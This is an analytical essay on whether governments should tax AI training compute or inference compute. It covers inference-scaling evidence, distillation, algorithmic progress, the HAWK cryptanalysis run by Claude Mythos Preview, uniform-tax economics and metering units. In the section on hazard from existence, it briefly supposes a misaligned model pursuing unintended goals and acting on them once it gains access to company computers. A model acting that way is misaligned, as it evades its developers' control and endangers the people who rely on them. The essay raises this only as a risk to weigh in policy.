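In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examined four techniques that save training compute while keeping or raising capability: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of inference. Each can leave a capable model below a legal threshold. California and the EU already count fine-tuning compute, and a tax could do the same. Inference at deployment is harder to cover because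 it happens after the developer has finished counting.

### How much of the gain comes from inference at deployment

A model can become more capable without more training compute if someone runs it for longer, the developer uses inference to produce training data, or someone finds a better algorithm. A tax on inference would apply to longer runs but would do much less about better algorithms. Lawmakers therefore need to know how much each of these three contributes.

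Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025, is the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of longer runs. Reinforcement learning for reasoning makes the model better at a given answer length and teaches it to make use of much longer answers, and Ord wanted to separate these two effects.

To do so, he needed a reasoning model and its base model. He chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which users call Sonnet 3.6. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through the points, and compared the base model's score with that line. The vertical gap between them is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length. The remaining increase along the line is the gain from longer reasoning.

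| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning is expensive. On MATH level 5, the model wrote up to 30 times as much as its base model, and each answer cost about 30 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, the increase was more than tenfold.

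Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training and about half to inference. They measured the effect of training by switching off the model's hidden reasoning and comparing it with its base model. Ord objects that even with reasoning switched off, the model wrote about twice as much as its base model, so their figure for training includes some of the gain from inference.

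Ord's shares depend partly on the order in which he counts the contributions of training and inference. The 28 points on MATH required both longer answers and the reinforcement learning that made them useful, since a base model that wrote 30 times as much would mostly ramble. His method credits all 28 to inference, which is reasonable for tax purposes because a user has to pay for the tokens to get the benefit.

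The evidence is also narrow, covering only two models, both now old and from the same company. Ord acknowledges that a straight line can't hold close to 100%, but he finds that the gain from longer reasoning is still larger with a curved line. He could not tell how the split would change if a developer did ten times as much reinforcement learning. That matters in 2026 because developers have since done much more of it. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training started at less than a tenth of pre-training compute and would have caught up within months at that pace, so the pace could not last long. Reinforcement learning counts as training in every law above, and a training tax would apply to more of this work as it grew.

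Later evidence supports Ord's main assumption. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so two models built on the same base should have nearly the same loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), data Anthropic released in December 2026 show nearly identical losses for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The same models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests.

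### Inference that goes into training

Inference used to train a new model adds capability that stays in its weights, whereas the capability a user gains from a long run lasts only for that task. This inference can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model that learned partly from GPT-4o's writing. That share is unusually high. Of the American and European definitions, only the European one would have included this compute in a training tax, and even that definition may be too simple. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Developers also use models to filter training data or add worked steps to mathematics problems. Epoch AI argues that FLOP totals capture this work poorly.

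Distillation is another gap in a tax on training compute. A small student model learns to imitate the internal predictions of a large teacher, and can learn more per FLOP this way than from ordinary text. An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the predictions, and train the student. Epoch AI finds that current policies usually count only the student's training.

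A tax handles this case better than a threshold. A threshold applies to one model at a time, so the student's total leaves out the FLOP used to train the teacher. Under a tax on every FLOP of training, the developer would already have paid tax on the teacher's training, unless a foreign company had trained the teacher or the training had finished before the tax began.

Epoch AI also lists reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. None of that compute directly produces the final model's weights, and the policies Epoch AI reviewed don't count it. Yet OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a general-purpose verifier with much of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

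A tax office would have trouble telling these uses apart. A developer might run a model in March to answer customers' questions and decide in June to train on the best answers. Nobody could have classified that compute correctly in March. If training and inference had different tax rates, the developer would have to record how it later used each output, and the tax office would have to audit those records.

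### Better algorithms

A better algorithm, in the broad sense that includes cleaner data and improvements to network design and training procedure, gives the same capability for less compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this one of her main objections to legal compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones from only a year or so before. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, for example, did better than Falcon with 180 billion. She argued that a fixed threshold is likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and indexes that combine compute with other signs of risk.

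In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how fast the relation between training compute and benchmark scores has changed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

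If those effects multiply, the combined saving is about 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. To keep the tax on a given level of ability constant, a government would have to raise its rate per FLOP by about 90% a year. This is only a rough guide, because the largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold.

The best evidence about leading models comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, which suggests that a tax office could not rely on outside estimates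 to check what a developer declares.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning. Those models therefore fall below California's threshold as California counts compute. The statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, guessed in reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

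This changes the threshold argument considerably. In 2024, a critic could say that a small model might one day fall below the 10^26 threshold and still be dangerous. By 2026, a leading developer had reported that several of its best models were already below that threshold.

### Reconciling Ord and Kaplan

Ord attributes most of the recent gain to inference and Kaplan attributes most of it to algorithms, but their claims conflict less than they appear to because they asked different questions. Ord compared a base model with the reasoning model built on it, and asked how much of the improvement remains when both write the same amount. Kaplan compared successive generations of models, and asked how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

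The categories also overlap. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is an algorithmic advance, but much of its benefit appears only when a user pays for long answers. Epoch AI has a method that compares the trend in capabilities with data on how much compute developers used, and attributes to software the progress that training compute doesn't explain. Under such a method, gains from longer reasoning would count as software progress.

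In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pre-training losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and he attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but scored only 137, though test settings differed between models. Since o3 reasons at length and GPT-4o doesn't, the 22-point gap between them reflects both better training and more inference. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap would remain if both models wrote equally long answers.

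In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that the best capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was then getting the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI, though many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, a good part of what looks like general algorithmic progress at Anthropic comes from the same technique that Ord studied, and depends partly on inference. This interpretation rests on sparse and noisy data, but it fits both accounts.

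The difference matters for a tax because an inference tax recovers only the part of a model's improvement that comes from inference. If a model improves because users run it ten times longer, a tax on inference collects ten times as much per task. If it improves because its developer found better training data, neither tax collects anything extra, and the inference tax may collect less, because newer models often need fewer tokens for a task that older ones could already do. Ord's evidence separates the causes better, while Kaplan's covers more models and is more recent. Together, they suggest that adding inference to the tax base would recover some of what a training tax misses, and that the rate would still have to rise as algorithms improved.

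Better algorithms do have a compute cost of their own, which most definitions of training leave out. Researchers test many ideas before a final training run, and most of those tests fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the process:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute for experiments while keeping labour fixed speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. The labour can come from people or from AI agents, which the developer runs through internal inference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% after allowing for the company's larger spending on experiments, and concludes that this makes rules limiting research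 compute look more attractive. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A tax on all the compute a developer uses before release would cover these experiments, unlike a tax on only the final training run. The necessary figures may already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how developers allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation.

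### How iterated distillation moves inference gains into the weights

Inference during training becomes more powerful when a developer repeats it. The procedure, known as iterated distillation and amplification, has three steps:

1. Run the current model with a lot of extra inference, so that it performs better than it normally would. This is amplification.
2. Train a new model to give the same answers directly, without the extra inference. This is distillation.
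3. Use the new model as the starting point and repeat.

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind published in 2017. As Ord describes it, the first model, M0, had no training in the game. Given a position, it guessed the best move and estimated who would win. A search program called M0 thousands of times per move to explore what might happen next, which gave much better moves than M0's first guess. Two copies of M0 with search played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The new version, M1, was stronger than M0 alone but weaker than M0 with search. M1 with search was stronger than all the earlier versions, and DeepMind used its games to train M2.

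After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games. With search, its final Elo rating was 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

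So the weights alone had reached professional strength from scratch, using only training data that inference had generated. Search still added 2,130 points. Distillation moved much of the capability into the weights, but it did not make inference at deployment unnecessary.

With a language model, a developer would let the model reason at length, keep the good answers, and train a new model to reach them with little or no reasoning. An invented example shows what this could do to a tax. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token and took 10^25 FLOP to train. In each round, it writes a million answers of 100,000 tokens each. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the writing takes

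10^6 × 10^5 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

The developer shortens each answer to 5,000 tokens and trains the next model on the result, which takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP more. Ten rounds take 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or 2.3% of the original training. At $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, the extra tax is $230,000. If the final model can answer in 5,000 tokens what the original model needed 100,000 to answer, a tax on tokens will raise 95% less revenue from the same tasks, with no loss of capability.

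The result depends heavily on the number of rounds. If the developer needed 1,160 rounds, as DeepMind did for Go, the total would be about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the original training run. A training tax would then collect $27 million if it included synthetic data and about $3.5 million if it did not.

Nobody knows how far this can go with language models. Go has simple rules and a definite winner, so every game provides a reliable training signal. With language models, Ord writes, the process might plateau early, need a larger model at every step, take too long per round, or work only in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In October 2025, he saw reason for caution because no developer had publicly succeeded.

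If it did work, he thinks it would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a recommendation that the state have the power to cap such development. The European threshold counts the inference but would still be of limited use here. Ord points out that its duties apply only when a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could run many rounds inside its own data centres without triggering them. A tax on training could fall due as soon as the chips ran, whether or not the company released the model.

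### Why defenders would keep a training measure

Ord and Epoch AI don't call for abandoning compute thresholds, and neither do Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to close the loopholes. Their main reason is that more inference helps large models too. If one model took a hundred times as much compute to train as another, using similar methods, it would usually stay ahead when both had the same budget for reasoning. The small model catches up only if its user spends much more on reasoning, and the gains from doing so eventually level off. The most capable systems should therefore still come from developers with very large training runs.

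Algorithmic progress may strengthen this argument. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a new network design saves about 10% of the compute in a 10^20 FLOP run but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would then gain less from the same published idea than a developer with many.

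Training compute also keeps its practical advantages, and Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler in 2024, sees a role for it in picking out models for scrutiny. A first filter can be an inexact measure of risk as long as it lets very few dangerous models through.

Kaplan's figures weaken this defence at 10^26 FLOP, since models that advanced the frontier were below that level. They weaken it less at the European threshold of 10^25, although Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A government could lower its threshold as algorithms improve, but each time it would have to inspect more harmless models. Ord suggests instead keeping 10^26 for pre-training alone and adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models whose developers have trained them to use large amounts of inference. The rules would then cover R1. He concedes that this would be more complicated and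 would make the threshold less clear, although clarity was its main attraction.

Training compute has to track danger more closely to work as a tax base than to work as a filter. Suppose the five most dangerous models in the world all took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and one took fifty times as much as another. A filter set at 10^25 would catch all five, and inspectors could then compare them. A tax per FLOP would charge one developer fifty times as much as the other, which makes sense only if its model is about fifty times as dangerous. The defenders' argument gives no reason to expect that. It does support a more limited training tax, charged to the few developers whose weights would do the most harm if stolen or misused. They would owe the same amount whether users later ran those weights for a minute per task or for a week.

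## Testing whether inference compute tracks risk more closely

Extra inference makes a model more capable, but that capability leads to harm only when someone misuses the model or loses control of it. Whether inference is a better thing to tax than training depends first on which harm a government wants to prevent.

### Hazard from existence and hazard from use

Some of a model's danger, the hazard from existence, is present as soon as its developer finishes training it. A thief may copy the weights, or the developer may publish them. The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, and may act on them the first time it gets access to the company's computers. The hazard from use grows as people run the model more, for instance when customers send more fraudulent messages, attack more networks or leave more agents working unsupervised.

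Every harm involves some inference, because weights do nothing until someone runs them. The two hazards differ in whether the taxpayer could reduce the harm by running the model less. If a company sells half as many tokens, its customers can commit less fraud with them, but a thief who already has the weights can still use them as much as before.

In symbols,

expected harm = E(T) + Σ pᵢ · D(T, Cᵢ)

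E is the hazard from existence, which depends on training compute T. Here T stands for everything that made the weights capable. The sum is the hazard from use over all tasks. For task i, pᵢ is the probability that the task is harmful, Cᵢ is the inference compute spent on it, and D is the damage a harmful task would do with that model and that much compute.

T appears in both terms, so a tax on training can reduce both hazards if it leads developers to train less capable models. It can do this only before a model is trained. Faivre and Cen advise that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce, and nobody can reduce T once the model exists. After that, only a tax on inference changes what users pay. An inference tax does little about E because thieves don't pay it, but it could make developers slightly less keen to build the next model by cutting the profit from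 selling that model's output.

Inference-time scaling also changes the hazard from existence, in two opposite ways. Ord considers a world in which models need a hundred times as much inference to perform at their best. Stealing weights to run a business would then save relatively little, because the thief would still have to pay for all that inference. But a thief who needed excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a biological weapon, would be better off than before, because weaker weights would now be worth stealing.

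The hazard from existence also doesn't grow evenly with the number of models. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as the next, which is why a flat carbon tax works well in theory. But the first published model that can help design a pathogen adds much more danger than the tenth, because by then anyone who wanted that help could already get it. A flat tax per FLOP would charge the developers of both models the same amount if they used the same compute.

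### The argument for taxing inference

An attacker pays for inference during the attack, on the task that does the damage. Training compute is much less closely tied to the harm, because a developer buys it months earlier for all future users, who all use the same weights, whether they are nurses or forgers.

Because an inference tax recurs, a government can also raise the rate if people discover after a model's release that it can help with a new kind of crime.

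Inference compute also rises with the effort someone puts into a task. No model AISI tested finished its simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so someone who seriously attempts such an attack must pay far more than someone who asks a chatbot how firewalls work.

The supply of inference limits how much a model can do, for good or ill. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed a hundred times as much inference, the same chips could run only tens of thousands. For any harm that requires many copies working at once, such as mass fraud, the amount of inference is a fairly direct measure of the threat's scale.

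Research on cars gives some idea of what a government loses when it regulates a product without considering how much people use it. American fuel-economy standards act like a tax on each car model based on how much petrol it burns per mile. They ignore how many miles it will travel before it is scrapped, which differs widely between models. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) fitted a straight line to each model's average lifetime emissions and its official rating. The rating explained 29% of the variation in emissions (an R² of 0.29). The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how buyers switch between products, R² equals the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the imperfect policy can achieve. Fuel-economy standards therefore deliver only about a quarter to a third of the benefit of a policy that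 also accounts for mileage.

A tax on training compute resembles the fuel-economy standard because it depends on the model itself and not on how much people use it. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that a policy based on an older, less accurate fuel-economy test still achieved more than 95% of the possible benefit. Leaving out mileage reduced the benefit much more than measuring fuel economy badly. By the same reasoning, a government could tolerate a rough count of tokens more easily than a tax base that left out use.

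Inference compute tracks harm less closely than fuel use does, which weakens the comparison. A litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon dioxide in any engine, so the amount of fuel burned is an almost perfect measure of the harm, whereas a million tokens can produce either a school timetable or a working cyberattack.

### Why the average token is a poor guide

People proposed taxing calls to language models before reasoning models existed. When GPT-4 was new, one objection was that such a tax would fall on ordinary useful work, where each extra call adds very little risk, and would miss training, where most of the danger arises. Calls were also so cheap that they were rarely the main cost of a dangerous project, so a tax large enough to stop one would have made calls unaffordable for everyone else.

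Inference-time scaling has weakened part of this objection. A serious attempt at a hard task can now cost tens of thousands of dollars in inference, so a tax on it is no longer trivial. The risk from extra use is also no longer always low. If a model needs 30 million tokens to complete an attack, the tokens that take it past that point add much more risk than the first few thousand.

The rest of the objection still holds. Most tokens go to harmless work, but a tax on total inference applies to all of them. Faivre and Cen point out that the tax also leaves out training and could push developers towards kinds of computing that don't pass through a metered service.

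Taxing only long runs would help, but the tax would still fall mostly on harmless use. Suppose a provider serves a trillion tokens a day, a tenth of them in 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens each. If five of those runs are attacks and everything else is harmless, attacks account for 0.05% of all tokens and 0.5% of the tokens in long runs. Restricting the tax to long runs therefore makes the harmful share of the tax base ten times as large, but 995 of the 1,000 taxed runs are still harmless. Many of those would be software agents doing an engineer's job.

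Some long runs also prevent harm. A company that searches its own software for security flaws may use the same model, instructions and budget as a criminal searching for a way in. The company repairs the flaws the model finds and the criminal exploits them, but nobody can tell which will happen from the number of tokens used. If defenders buy most of the inference used for this work, a tax may prevent more repairs than attacks.

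### One long run: the attack on HAWK

A case from July 2026 shows how much a single run can matter. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

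The work took about 60 hours and would have cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. A single researcher, not a specialist in that branch of cryptography, mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to break a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the original security would have required doubling the key size, and HAWK would then have lost much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the standards process.

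In a parallel project that also cost about $100,000, Mythos Preview used a billion output tokens to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. A firm with 10,000 employees produces as many tokens in a day if each employee generates 100,000 tokens of emails and summaries. With a tax of $10 per million output tokens, the cryptography project and the firm's day of work would each be taxed $10,000. Total volume gives no reason to worry about one more than the other, but they differ clearly in inference per task, because the firm's tokens are spread over many thousands of small jobs.

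Finding HAWK's weakness early prevented harm, because nobody was using the scheme yet, so the result is not a reason to tax the project more. Anthropic told the designers in June, the month before it published the result. A criminal or a hostile government could have spent the same sum on a scheme that banks already relied on and kept the result secret. Anthropic warns that many ciphers now in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. A tax based on the length of the run would charge Anthropic and the attacker the same amount.

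The token tax might also not have applied to the run, because Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge at the point of sale and Anthropic was using its own model. Even if it had applied, an extra $10,000 would probably not have stopped anyone willing to spend $100,000 on breaking a signature scheme.

Training was decisive too. Anthropic writes that language models went in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had overlooked. If the same $100,000 had been spent on a model from 2025, its 60 hours of work would probably have failed. In the formula for expected harm, D depends on both T and C, and a large C does little damage when T is too low. A government that taxes every token at the same rate would tax the older model's useless tokens as much as the newer model's dangerous ones.

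Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, gives a more modest account of the run's achievement in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believes only one small step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The run may therefore have brought the discovery forward by only a short time, though even a short lead could be valuable to an attacker.

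This was also a success that Anthropic chose to publish, and large budgets don't always lead to such large improvements. Anthropic's work on three other widely studied algorithms, including SHA-1, improved the known attacks by less than a factor of ten. The length of a run reflects the effort spent and is only a rough guide to what that effort achieved.

### The best single rate when harms differ

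A government that can't tell attackers from office workers has to charge them the same rate. The economist Peter Diamond, in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), worked out what that rate should be. His subject was congestion, where some people impose higher costs on others than their neighbours do but everyone pays the same price. The best uniform tax is the average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each person's use responds to the price:

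t* = Σ eᵢ · bᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here eᵢ is the harm that one more unit of use by person i does to others, and bᵢ is the number of units that person gives up when the tax rises by $1.

Suppose the tax is already t and rises slightly. Each person reduces their use in proportion to bᵢ. Each unit given up spares others a harm of eᵢ, but society also loses t, because the person valued that unit at t more than it cost to produce. If they had valued it less, they would already have stopped buying it. The net gain per unit is therefore eᵢ − t. Raising the tax is worthwhile until these gains and losses, weighted by bᵢ, add up to zero, which happens at t*.

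An invented example with two users shows how much the weights matter. An office uses 900 million tokens a month and harms nobody. An attacker uses 100 million, and each million does $10 of expected harm. When the tax rises by $1 per million tokens, the office cuts its use by 18 million tokens. If the attacker cuts 2 million, both have reduced their use by 2%, and the best tax is

(0 × 18 + 10 × 2) / (18 + 2) = $1 per million tokens

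This equals the average harm per million tokens. If the attacker responds less or more than that, the answer changes:

| Attacker's cut per $1 of tax (million tokens) | Best uniform tax (per million tokens) | Share of the ideal tax's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.27 | 2.7% |
| 2 | $1.00 | 10% |
| 8 | $3.08 | 30.8% |

The ideal tax would charge the attacker $10 per million tokens and the office nothing. In the middle row, it would make society $100 a month better off, compared with $10 for the best uniform tax. The uniform tax prevents $20 of harm, but the two users lose $10 of benefit net of production cost, including $1 lost by the attacker. A government that did not count the attacker's benefit would choose a somewhat higher rate.

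Now suppose the office is a security team, and each million tokens it uses prevents $1 of harm to other people. Its e is then −1, and the best tax in the middle row falls from $1.00 to $0.10. Even a small benefit per token can remove most of the reason for the tax when defenders use far more inference than attackers and cut back more when taxed.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how strongly dangerous users respond to price, but their response probably depends on why they are dangerous. A state or criminal gang that expects millions from a successful attack will barely notice a 10% tax. A firm that leaves hundreds of agents running unsupervised because tokens are cheap may cut back quickly. A uniform tax on inference is therefore better at reducing careless use than malicious use. A uniform tax on training has a similar weakness, since a company that expects billions in revenue from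 a frontier model may respond less than a university laboratory whose models endanger nobody.

Petrol taxes are a practical test of Diamond's result, because old, dirty cars produce far more local air pollution per litre than new ones. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that even the best uniform petrol tax removes less than a third of the economic loss from that pollution. The weights in this case were favourable, because drivers of dirtier cars respond more to fuel prices. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, this difference makes the health benefits of a petrol tax about 90% larger than they would otherwise be. A token tax could easily do worse, because harm varies far more between tokens than between litres of petrol, and the most dangerous users may respond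 least to the tax.

Diamond also showed that the simple rule can fail when one person's demand depends on what others do. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of MIT teaching notes, gives an example with two drivers who each make the other worse off. One driver responds to the toll and the other to traffic. A higher toll discourages the first driver, the second then drives more because the road is clearer, and the best toll is zero. Something similar could happen in cybersecurity. If a tax led defenders to search less for flaws, attackers would find more unrepaired ones and gain more from each attack. They might then buy more inference despite the tax.

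### Comparing the three bases

Harm per token varies too much for total inference to be a good measure of risk. Inference per task comes closer to the hazard from use, because it separates a determined effort from ordinary work, but it is much harder to measure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four count tokens for each request, with separate counts for reasoning tokens and cached text, but none reports the energy a request uses. These records cover individual requests, whereas a project like the one on HAWK combines the work of several agents, each of which may make many requests. To tax a task, somebody would have to decide which requests belong to it.

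Providers keep these records mainly to bill customers, who can check them against their own records. That check offers less protection when the provider itself wants to hide something. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and rated none of them adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Any tax base that relies on volume also misses harm from a few short queries and the use of models that people run on their own machines.

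A tax on training compute has better timing, because it is due before anyone can steal, publish or misuse the weights. But training compute now tracks harm less closely than it did, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Token counts could become outdated in the same way if iterated distillation works for language models.

A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would avoid the choice between training and inference because, as Faivre and Cen note, it would reach both. Companies that own their data centres would escape it unless it also covered their own use. The tax would still charge the same for harmless and dangerous computing, so it would cover more computing without tracking risk more closely.

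Of the three tax bases, training compute best matches the hazard from a model's existence, and inference per task best matches the hazard from its use. Total inference is easy to meter at commercial providers, but it is the weakest of the three as the sole base for a tax meant to price catastrophic risk.

| Criterion | Training compute | Total inference | Inference per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to harm | Fair for theft, release and misalignment; poor for harm that grows with use | Poor, except for harms that need many copies, such as mass fraud | Fair for long, difficult operations; most long runs are still harmless |
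| Timing | Good: due before anyone can misuse the weights, but fixed afterwards | Fair: recurs with use, but too late to prevent theft or release | Fair: rises during a dangerous run, but too late to prevent theft or release |
| Measurability | Good for large runs by known developers | Good at commercial providers | Poor: providers record requests, and one task can involve many |
| Coverage | Fair: includes unreleased models, but misses later use | Fair: includes all commercial use, but misses training and self-hosted models | Poor: misses short dangerous queries as well as training and self-hosted models |

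## Choosing what to meter and setting the rate

A tax on inference needs a unit to count and a rate per unit. A government could count tokens, the arithmetic operations that produce them, the hours chips run, the electricity chips use, or the money customers pay. The choice of unit largely determines who pays the tax, because the same task can be large by one measure and tiny by another.

### What each unit counts

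Providers already count tokens for every request, and Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* predicts that a tax on computing would most likely use those counts. But each company splits text with its own tokenizer, and the count also depends on the language of the text. If one provider splits a report into 1 million tokens and another splits the same report into 1.3 million, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be 50 cents for the first and 65 cents for the second.

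The compute needed for each token varies between models. A model that used ten times as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V3 would need ten times the compute, so a flat charge per token would tax DeepSeek-V3 ten times as heavily per operation, even though the larger model would usually be more capable.

Agents reread text as they work, so the tax on them depends on whether reread tokens count. The 100-step agent described earlier writes 100,000 new tokens and rereads 4.95 million. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would be $2.53 if the government counts every token and 5 cents if it counts only new ones. Excluding cached tokens would make sense, but someone would then have to check which tokens came from the cache.

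Senator Kelly's bill is meant to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Leahey reports that it uses a different unit, 10 kilobytes of binary data. At one byte per character and roughly four characters per token, that is about 2,500 tokens of English. Bytes solve the tokenizer problem because they are the same size at every company, but they measure the size of the data, not the computation used to produce it. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, the same as 250,000 tokens of text. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes the tax base as generated data. If that meant only the data a customer receives, a company whose model reasoned for 100,000 tokens and then answered "yes" would owe almost nothing for that answer.

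A tax on FLOP would cover hidden reasoning and would not depend on the tokenizer. Irwin and colleagues concede that it may be easier to audit than a token tax. Large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it goes to training or inference. Irwin and colleagues' main objection is that a provider that finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations would pay half the tax, even though those tokens replace just as much human work. The objection also applies to a tax meant to address risk, because a cyberattack that takes half as many operations does the same damage. A token tax has a similar weakness, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task.

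Chip-hours are even easier to check, because an inspector only needs to know which chips ran and for how long. But faster chips perform more operations per hour, so a flat charge per chip-hour would tax each of their operations less. To prevent this, the government would need a separate rate for each type of chip.

The economist Brian Albrecht lists chip-hours, processing power and data-centre electricity as things a compute tax might cover. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, he argues that any such tax is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, which favour higher output. He accepts that it would reduce the activity it taxes. A corrective tax is meant to do that, so his criticism applies mainly to taxes meant to raise revenue.

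Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that H.R. 10102, introduced by Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, and suggests spending the money on things such as affordable housing and hazardous-waste sites. The charge would add little to the cost of a single task. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the tax is 1 cent an hour, or 0.3% of the rent. A project that spent $100,000 renting such chips would owe about $333. An electricity meter also can't separate training from inference, or either of them from ordinary web hosting.

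A tax on inference sales needs no technical meter because it can be calculated from existing invoices. It covers hidden reasoning at whatever price the provider charges, and it taxes cached text less if the provider sells it at a discount. It works badly when nobody sells the inference, as when a company offers a free chatbot, a developer runs its own model, or a user runs downloaded weights.

| Unit | Who can check it | What changes the tax when the task stays the same |
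|---|---|---|
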